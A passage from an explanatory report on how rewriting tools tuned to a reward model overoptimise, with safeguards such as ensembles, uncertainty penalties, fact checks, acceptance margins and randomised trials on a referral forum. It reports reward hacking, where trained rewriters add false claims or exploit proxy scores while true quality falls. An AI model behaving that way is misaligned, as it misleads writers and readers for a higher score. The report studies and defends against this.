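Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out models from different families. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where texts that one model rated highly tended to get low ratings from the other. Advertisements and job requests are open-ended writing, so two developers who each used only one of these models could have drawn opposite conclusions. Afrin and Shihab recommend combining checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a model. For a referral request, a developer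 could count the facts kept from the draft and collect a small sample of human judgements.

### Averaging several scorers

Another defence is to average the scores of several reward models, known as an *ensemble*. If one model overrates "cosy" and the others don't, averaging reduces the error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why this helps. Averaging can bring the score closer to the true reward on the original model's texts, and the closer it is, the more of the gain from optimising the score carries over to the true reward.

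How much it helps depends on $\rho$, the average correlation between the models' errors. Afrin and Shihab use this formula for $J$ models with equally large errors:

$$\text{effective number of models} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were worth only about 1.5 models with unrelated errors, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 1.8.

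A developer can find some of the remaining errors by looking for texts on which the models disagree, but this won't reveal errors that all the models share. Suppose four models all give a rewrite 8 out of 10. Its quality could be 8, or it could be 6 with all four models overrating it by two points. The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer needs evidence other than the scores, such as readers' responses, to tell them apart.

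Afrin and Shihab also used five models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the average score found a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the single model that had done best on earlier problems. More elaborate methods, such as using the lowest of the five scores, reached at most 10.8%, and none was reliably better than the plain average. Perfect choices would have reached about 37%. The language model that wrote the answers was tiny and got only 3% right, so these differences rest on a few problems. Averaging did clearly reduce how far the chosen answers were overrated.

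An ensemble can also fail when a developer trains on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained to solve school mathematics problems using the average judgement of four language models, including itself, as the training signal. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average judgement kept rising. *UMM-RM* (2025) points out that ensembles also often take more resources to train or run.

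### Penalising unfamiliar text

A reward model tends to be least reliable on texts unlike those it learned from, so a developer can lower the scores of such texts. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, had a reward model estimate the variance $\Lambda$ of each score $r$ and tried two penalties:

$$r - k\sqrt{\Lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r - k\Lambda$$

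The constant $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. If one rewrite scores 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and another scores 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.02, then the first formula with $k=1$ gives 0.40 and 0.45, so the second rewrite ranks higher. In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 answers, both penalties reduced overoptimisation, with little difference between them.

*From Curiosity to Caution* uses a different estimate. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, and the size of its error becomes the penalty. These are the shares of correct answers when the system chose from 512:

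| Choice based on | School mathematics | Harder mixed reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 71.5% | 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 22.1% |

Surprisingly, picking the most ordinary answer without using the score (last row) did almost as well as the combination on mathematics and twice as well on the harder tasks. The penalty helped partly because it counteracted a reward model that was making the choice worse.

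It isn't clear that this would work for rewriting. In mathematics, a model's most common answer is often right, but the most ordinary advertisement might be safe but easy to ignore. A penalty would also count against an unusual phrase that a writer chose on purpose.

### Limiting distance and length, and stopping early

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, though it can fail when a reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments the penalty had little more effect than stopping training early. With it, the gold score levelled off sooner but was no higher at any given KL divergence. The proxy score was higher at the same divergence, so the gap between the two widened. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

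A length penalty deals with only one known fault. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) first rewarded a chatbot only for long replies, then added terms for other faults. With the length reward alone, the replies' scores from a large reward model, which stood in for human judgement, rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell. Multiplying the reward by the share of three-word sequences that weren't repeats made the decline smaller. Multiplying it by the reply's relevance to the question removed most of the decline.

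Each term fixed a fault that Kim and Seo had noticed, but a rewriter may also have faults that nobody has noticed. Short training runs may not reveal them. An earlier study found that rewarding length alone worked well, but its training stopped within 400 steps, before the point where the decline began in Kim and Seo's experiment.

Stopping early works only if the developer knows when to stop, and the score can't show this because it keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. Ye and Benton looked for the peak in true reward by collecting expert grades at regular intervals during training, typically 100 at a time. The peak came at quite different points in different runs, even with the same data, so the stopping point from one run is a poor guide to the next. They also found it difficult to repair a model once it had passed the peak, so a developer should save copies of the model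 during training.

### Training the reward model to ignore style

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to correct the reward model itself. They use a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy, and to rewrite answers so they are better or worse in one of them. They then train the reward model on the resulting pairs so that it learns which differences matter.

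Srivastava and colleagues train the reward model to ignore differences that don't matter by attaching two answers to a question that neither addresses and labeling them a tie. One answer may be longer or better formatted, but both are useless for that question, so the model learns to score them equally.

On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, this method raised one model's accuracy to 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method with a similar aim. When the models each chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred the new model's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. But much of the sensitivity to wording remained. When the researchers altered the test texts without changing their meaning, the new model's accuracy fell by 19.8%, not much less than the 21.5%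 fall with the earlier method.

The method assumes that style has no effect on the true result. That is reasonable for the correctness of an answer but often false for clicks. Nextdoor's readers seem to have avoided subject lines that looked like marketing, and a reward model trained to ignore style would miss this. A developer would also need a language model that can already identify which qualities cause success, but for referral requests, the reward model is supposed to learn those qualities.

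### Safeguards for revising someone's own text

Rewriting, unlike writing from scratch, starts with an acceptable version. A system should always keep that draft as a candidate, so that it can send the draft if all the rewrites are poor.

The rewriter can also leave strong drafts unedited. In Chu and Huang's fuller workflow, the stronger half of requests gained only 0.2 points on average. Returning those drafts unedited would have reduced the overall average gain by 0.1 points and avoided any risk of changing half the writers' meaning or voice.

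Edits should use only facts that the writer supplied. Instructing the model to do this isn't enough, since El and Zou's models made more false claims after training even though their prompts told them to stay truthful. A stricter design would first list the facts in the draft and then ask the writer for anything missing. If the engineer hasn't said which programming languages she knows, the tool can ask her and leave them out if she doesn't answer.

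A separate check should then compare the rewrite with the draft to find any claims the rewriter added, dropped or reversed. The result should be a pass or a fail, not a number added to the score. If a false claim carries a 10-point penalty but raises the predicted success by 12 points, the false version will still get the higher combined score.

Repeated attempts can also select for false claims that the check misses. If the check misses 5% of false claims and the rewriter submits a new false version after each rejection, the chance that at least one passes in 20 tries is 64%. Limiting the rewriter to two or three attempts, after which the writer keeps her draft, removes most of this risk.

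Finally, the writer should choose which version to use, with the changes marked. She may prefer one that scores lower, for example because it keeps the words "really struggling". If the tool shows the scores, she may defer to a difference too small to mean anything.

### A rule for accepting an edit

A developer can combine several of these safeguards by accepting an edit only if it passes the fact check and raises the score by more than a margin of error. The margin should grow with the number of versions compared, because the highest-scoring of many versions is more likely to be overrated.

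Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the error in a predicted gain. Afrin and Shihab prove a bound that can supply the margin. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, none of $K$ versions is overrated by more than

$$\text{margin} = s\sqrt{2\log(K/\delta)}$$

Suppose $s$ is three points (an invented figure) and $\delta$ is 10%. The margin is 6.4 points for one rewrite, 8.1 for four and 9.6 for 16. These are four rewrites of the engineer's request, which scored 0.39:

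| Rewrite | Score | Gain | Fact check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 13 points | Fails, because it says she led a payments team | Reject |
| B | 0.49 | 10 points | Passes | Offer beside the draft |
| C | 0.45 | 6 points | Passes | Reject, because the gain is below 8.1 points |
| D | 0.36 | −3 points | Passes | Reject |

The margin covers all four versions at once, so it still applies to B after the fact check removes A.

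The 10% is a share of all drafts, not of accepted edits. Out of 100 drafts, at most about 10 should end with an accepted edit that brings no real gain. If the tool accepted edits to only 20 of those drafts, up to half of those edits could be mistakes.

The formula also assumes that errors average to zero. If the reward model gives every machine-written text a bonus of four points, the developer has to first subtract four points from each gain, and B would then fail.

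The rule rejects many edits that would have helped. In Chu and Huang's fuller workflow, 61% of single rewrites scored higher than their drafts. If the score changes have the same spread as in the basic workflow, about 37% would exceed the 6.4-point margin.

The hardest part is finding $s$, which requires outcomes for rewrites as well as old posts. Afrin and Shihab tried to establish a similar guarantee on real mathematics problems, but their 80 test cases gave a margin too wide to be useful. They estimate that a precise margin would require about 100,000 pairs of answers. Most developers will have to set the margin partly by judgement.

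### Updating the reward model with expert feedback

Ye and Benton correct the reward model's errors as training reveals them, whereas the safeguards above all take those errors as given. Their method trains the writer on a proxy reward model, collects the expert's comments and grades on the writer's latest texts, updates the proxy, and continues training. The proxy therefore learns from the kind of text the writer now produces, including text that exploits the proxy's earlier mistakes.

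They tried updating the proxy, itself a language model, either by changing only its grading instructions or by retraining it on the expert's feedback. The table gives each method's gain as a share of the gain from training directly on the expert's grades. Direct training took on the order of 100,000 grades.

| Method | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never updated | 8% | 39% |
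| New grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retrained proxy | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

New grading instructions helped mainly the first time. After that, the writer's texts had changed in ways that further instructions couldn't correct, and for the research plans, new instructions worked no better than the original proxy. Retraining kept helping over several rounds. Ye and Benton also found that choosing examples for the grading instructions from the texts on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most worked no better than choosing them at random.

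The evidence is promising but limited. Ye and Benton tested two tasks and ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was a language model, which could grade thousands of texts. Their smallest version for stories started with 3,000 graded texts and added 1,500 per round. A person who spent five minutes on each text would need 250 hours to grade the first 3,000.

An expert's opinion also differs from a reader's response. An experienced recruiter could recognise a polished but empty request, though she might not know which of two good requests would draw more offers on Blind. A company with live users can instead update its model on new outcomes, as Nextdoor does when a daily comparison shows that the model's accuracy has dropped.

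The kind of feedback seems to matter as much as the amount. When Ye and Benton trained the proxy on the expert's grades without the comments, overoptimisation set in within 200 steps after every update, even with as much data as their most expensive version. Training on the comments alone worked as well as training on both. A click is like a grade without comments, and so is the yes or no to which Chu and Huang reduced the replies to each request. Any replies that explain why a reader didn't offer to help might teach a reward model more than that label does.

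## Testing revisions on real outcomes

A randomised trial can show whether people who use the rewrites do better than they would have with their own words, and it can also test the score. A developer who only limits, averages and corrects the score may not find out whether the rewrites help.

### A trial for referral requests

Suppose people about to post on Blind can join a trial. Each submits a draft, and the system writes and scores a revision of it. Half of the writers, chosen at random, see the revision and can use it, while the other half post as usual. Any other differences between the two groups, such as in qualifications or employers, are due to chance.

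Each person should be randomly assigned to a group once. Someone who posts three requests stays in the same group, and only the first request counts, because results from the same person are not independent.

Researchers need to choose the main outcome, such as at least one comment offering a referral within seven days, before they start. If they look at five unrelated measures afterwards, there is a 23% chance that at least one shows a difference at the 5% level by luck alone. They should also set the end date in advance, since stopping as soon as the result looks good produces false successes too.

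Chu and Huang's phrase search would be a risky way to count offers here. If the rewriter often ends its rewrites with "please DM me", a willing employee may answer "sent", and a search for "DM me" would miss the offer. It is safer to have people label the comments without knowing which group each comes from.

The trial should also count harms, such as false claims in the posted text, facts that the rewriter dropped, complaints from employees and offers that employees later withdraw. Detecting rare harms requires a large sample. If checkers find no false claims in 300 posts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

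### When users decline or edit the revision

Some writers will keep their own words, and others will use only part of the revision. Analysts should still compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, regardless of which text they posted. This is called *intention-to-treat* analysis.

Suppose the revisions have no effect, and half of the writers in each group are confident engineers who succeed 50% of the time and refuse a revision if offered one. The rest succeed 30% of the time and accept it. If we compare only the people who used a revision with the whole draft group, the success rates are 30% and 40%, so a useless tool looks harmful. If we compare everyone who was offered a revision with the whole draft group, both rates are 40%, which correctly shows no effect.

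The intention-to-treat comparison measures the effect of offering the tool, which a platform needs to know before launching it. Scaling that up to estimate the effect on people who use a revision assumes that the offer changes nothing for those who decline. This is doubtful here, because a writer might reject the revision and still copy its idea of mentioning her six years of experience. It's also unclear whether a writer who keeps half of the revision's sentences counts as having used it.

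Another design avoids most of this. Each writer edits the revision until they would be happy to post either version, and then a random draw picks one. Nearly everyone posts the version they drew, so the comparison measures the effect of the text. This design leaves out people who would never accept a revision.

### How many requests the trial needs

For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of requests in each group is about

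$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Detecting a rise from 35% to 40% requires about 1,470 requests in each group.

Chu and Huang collected about 14,000 requests from Blind in 37 weeks, or about 380 a week. Their summary of scores covers 11,358 of them.

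| Rise to detect | Requests in each group | Time needed if everyone on Blind took part |
|---|---|---|
| 35% to 40% | 1,470 | 8 weeks |
| 35% to 37.5% (the same effect if half of the users decline) | 5,800 | 31 weeks |
| 46% to 48.8% (the average gain predicted for the fuller workflow) | 5,000 | 26 weeks |
| 46% to 46.2% (the part of that gain due to the explainer) | 980,000 | 99 years |

At the lower count, the first trial would take about ten weeks, or well over a year if only one writer in ten agreed to join. The last row is a good reason to have a score, because no trial on Blind could detect a difference that small.

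A trial of the minimum size also gives a rough estimate. If the researchers observe a rise of five points with 1,470 requests in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points. If the score is calibrated, its spread on Blind implies that it explains about 7% of the variation in success, so the researchers could make the trial about 7% smaller by adjusting for each draft's score.

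### Comparing real gains with predicted gains

Because the system scores a revision for everyone, including people who never see it, the analysts can sort all the writers by predicted gain and compare the two groups at each level. These results are invented:

| Average predicted gain | Success in the draft group | Success in the revision group | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 points | 46% | 43% | −3 points |
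| +4 points | 40% | 42% | +2 points |
| +14 points | 33% | 40% | +7 points |

On a plot of real gain against predicted gain, these points lie on a line with a slope of 0.5. The score ranks the revisions correctly, but the predicted gains are twice the real ones. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra point of predicted gain matches one extra point of real gain, and a slope of 0 would mean that predicted gain is useless for choosing revisions. If every real gain were four points lower, the slope would still be 0.5, but the score would also overrate all machine-written text by a fixed amount.

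With 1,470 requests in each group and predicted gains as spread out as those on Blind, the slope's margin of error would be about ±0.3, enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from 0 but not from 0.8. This assumes that everyone in the revision group posts the revision. If only half do, at every level of predicted gain, the slope will be 0.5 even if the score predicts gains perfectly.

A slope measured on single revisions may not hold when the system picks the best of several versions. Researchers could test this by adding groups that receive the best of four revisions and the best of 16. Suppose the average predicted gains for one, four and 16 versions are 3, 9 and 14 points, and the real gains are 2, 6 and 6. The developer should then stop at four versions, because going to 16 added no real gain. Detecting small differences between these groups requires much larger samples than comparing revisions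 with drafts. At a minimum, the trial should include a group whose revisions are chosen from as many versions as the developer intends to use at launch.

### Forecasts from human ratings

Trials take months, so it would be useful to forecast the gain from ratings that people can give in an afternoon. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a method for small amounts of optimisation. People rate a sample of texts, with at least two ratings for each. From the ratings and the scores, Choi and colleagues estimate two numbers, $A$ and $B$, and forecast the rise in the average rating as

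$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence from the original mix of texts. $A$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the correlation between score and rating, times the standard deviation of the ratings. $B$ corrects for how the ratings behave as the selection concentrates on high scores, and a negative value means the gain starts to level off. With a correlation of 0.5, a standard deviation of one point, $B = -0.3$ and $K = 0.1$, the forecast is 0.22 − 0.03, or 0.19 points. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n has the same form, but they fitted it after optimising, whereas this method forecasts the gain beforehand.

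Choi and colleagues estimated the two numbers on 30% of the texts in each dataset and tested the forecast on the rest. For summaries with $K$ at 0.1, giving more weight to high-scoring texts raised the average rating by 0.215 points, and the forecast was off by 0.017 on average. A forecast using $A$ alone was off by 0.031. When GPT-4o supplied the scores, the average rating rose by 0.068 points and the forecast was off by 0.012 on average.

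However, Choi and colleagues rely on the forecast only up to a $K$ of 0.10. This range is narrow, since always picking the higher-scoring of two versions gives a $K$ of 0.19. A developer would just reach the limit by picking the higher-scoring version for three requests in four and a random version for the rest.

They also trained a small language model on pairs of better and worse answers. In that test, a second reward model replaced the human raters. The gain was 0.021, about half of the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have given at the same $K$. The forecast was off by 0.017, about 80% of the actual gain. The method seems more useful for deciding whether to try gentle selection than for predicting the results of training.

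In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tested whether experts have a clearer preference when the gap in score is bigger. Their reward model, trained on AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, scores writing from 1 to 10. For each of 100 AI-written drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing text, a language model produced 20 edited versions. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random edit and the highest-scoring edit, with three writers judging each set.

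The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Choosing the edit by score therefore seems to have helped more than editing itself, even though Chakrabarty and colleagues probably improved the random edit's rank by first removing edits that scored below the draft.

An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when the scores differed by 0.5 points or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Users would therefore learn almost nothing from a tool that displayed a gain of 0.3 points on this scale. Chakrabarty and colleagues show that agreement rises with the gap, but this doesn't establish that their model is well calibrated, as they claim, because the model doesn't predict a percentage that they could compare with the 55% or the 80%.

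Both studies collected ratings, but neither recorded outcomes such as clicks, sales or offers. The two can differ, since professional writers may dislike a cliché that sells kitchen equipment.

### When the intended outcome is slow or rare

Offers arrive within days, but an interview may take months and is much rarer. If 3% of requests led to an interview, detecting a rise to 3.5% would take about 20,000 requests in each group, or two years of everything posted on Blind. Medical researchers have the same difficulty measuring survival, so they often use a *surrogate*, an earlier outcome that stands in for the one they care about.

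In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. For a treatment $W$, a surrogate $S$ and a final outcome $Y$, it requires

$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S)$$

For offers to be a valid surrogate for interviews, knowing whether a request was a revision must not help predict an interview once an analyst knows whether the request drew an offer. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* adds that a surrogate that passes for one treatment can fail for another. Offers might be a good surrogate when testing a tool that corrects grammar but a poor one when testing a tool that adds emotional appeals.

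When the criterion fails, a treatment can improve the surrogate and harm the final outcome, even though the two normally go together. This is the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved it, and later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death. An invented version for referral requests looks like this:

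| | Drafts | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests with an offer | 400 | 500 |
| Interviews after an offer | 80 (20%) | 60 (12%) |
| Interviews without an offer | 12 (2%) | 10 (2%) |
| All interviews | 92 | 70 |

In both columns, a request with an offer is far more likely to lead to an interview than one without. The revisions get 25% more offers but lead to 24% fewer interviews, because more of their offers come from people whose companies have no suitable opening.

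*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses older data to predict a final outcome from several early outcomes and what is known about each person. It then applies that prediction to everyone in a trial and compares the two groups' average predictions.

An index fitted to the drafts above, with offers as its only early outcome, would predict 110 interviews for the revisions (500 × 20% + 500 × 2%). Now suppose an offer leads to an interview 40% of the time if the company has a suitable opening and never if it doesn't. Companies with suitable openings made 200 of the drafts' offers but only 150 of the revisions' offers. An index that also used openings would correctly predict 70 interviews for the revisions (150 × 40% + 500 × 2%).

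The method depends on three assumptions. Assignment to the two groups must be as good as random, which a trial guarantees. The treatment must affect the final outcome only through the early outcomes in the index, and no hidden factor can affect both the early and the final outcomes. And the relationship between early and final outcomes must be the same in the older data as in the trial.

Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which breaks the method if clicks are the only surrogate. In the older data, people who clicked on informative ads often bought something, but people who click on the new ad aren't interested in the product. Adding time spent on the shop's website as a second surrogate should reduce the error. Hidden factors are harder to deal with. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024)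 points out that they can bias the index even if the whole effect passes through the early outcomes. For instance, well-qualified engineers may get more offers and more interviews, so old data would exaggerate what an extra offer is worth.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, with nine years of results. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those years. They estimated 6.1 points from only the first six quarters of outcomes, using an index fitted to three other Californian sites. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gives 11.7 points, which is too high because the benefit later faded. With only one quarter of outcomes, the index gave 1.1 points. They could tell that six quarters were enough because they had the nine-year results, and they suggest building a library of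 indices that have passed such tests.

Technology companies seem to have had more success with simple measures. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, most from online platforms. They agreed that the short-run effect on a measure is often hard to beat as a guide to the long-run effect, and that effects rarely change sign. But they mostly judged a guide by whether it led to the right decision. The simple estimate for Riverside would also have passed that test, because it had the right sign, even though it was nearly twice the actual size.

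The exceptions matter for anyone who rewrites subject lines or ads. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts also warned against gaming a surrogate. If users who return on day 7 tend to stay until day 60, a company can send everyone a notification on day 7, but the extra users who return that day may not stay any longer.

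Some companies could learn the relationship from past experiments instead of from individual users, as *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes. This requires at least as many long experiments as early measures, and usually many more. If one group happens to contain more active people, its early and late results will both be high, so the two will seem linked even when the treatments did nothing. A company can remove this false link by randomly splitting the people in each experiment into two halves, then taking the early result from one half and the late result from the other. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate an index without running at least some long experiments.

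### Users who affect each other, and effects that change

If writers compete for the same referrals, a trial that gives half of them the tool will overstate the effect of giving it to everyone. Researchers can instead randomize by week, so that all participants have the tool in some weeks and none do in others. This makes the estimate much less precise, because requests in the same week are affected by the same news and go to the same readers. With 380 requests a week and a correlation of just 0.01 between outcomes in the same week, the trial would need 4.8 times as many requests. Detecting a rise from 35% to 40% would then take about 37 weeks, as long as the period covered by Chu and Huang's whole dataset. Even this design misses effects that carry over from one week to the next, such as readers growing tired of the rewriter's style.

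Because requests on Blind follow the recruitment seasons, comparing revisions from September with drafts from June would mix the tool's effect with the season's. A new style may also get attention only while it is new. Short trials mostly reach very active users, who may respond differently from people who visit once a month. A platform can track how the tool's effect changes over time by continuing to withhold it from a small random group after launch.

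### Testing on people who need work

Someone who has just lost her job may get only one good chance to ask for help. She should know that she is in a trial, see exactly what will appear under her name, and be able to refuse without losing access to anything. Changing her words without telling her would be unacceptable even if the revision were better.

Random assignment is fair only while nobody has good reason to think that one version is worse, which limits how researchers can test the score. Including revisions with low predicted gains makes the slope easier to measure, but if the score is reliable, the writers who get them lose offers. Researchers could compromise by including revisions with small predicted losses and excluding those with large ones. Someone outside the team should also check the results on dates set in advance and stop the trial if the revision group is clearly doing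 worse or its posts contain false claims.

Employees who read the requests are also part of the experiment, and they can't easily consent before opening a post, but the forum can at least announce that a trial is running. Posting invented requests to avoid the risk to job seekers would deceive the employees and use up favours meant for real people.

Launching a tool without a trial doesn't avoid these problems. If the tool lowers the chance of an offer by three percentage points and 10,000 people use it, about 300 of them miss an offer they would otherwise have received, and nobody finds out because there is no comparison group.
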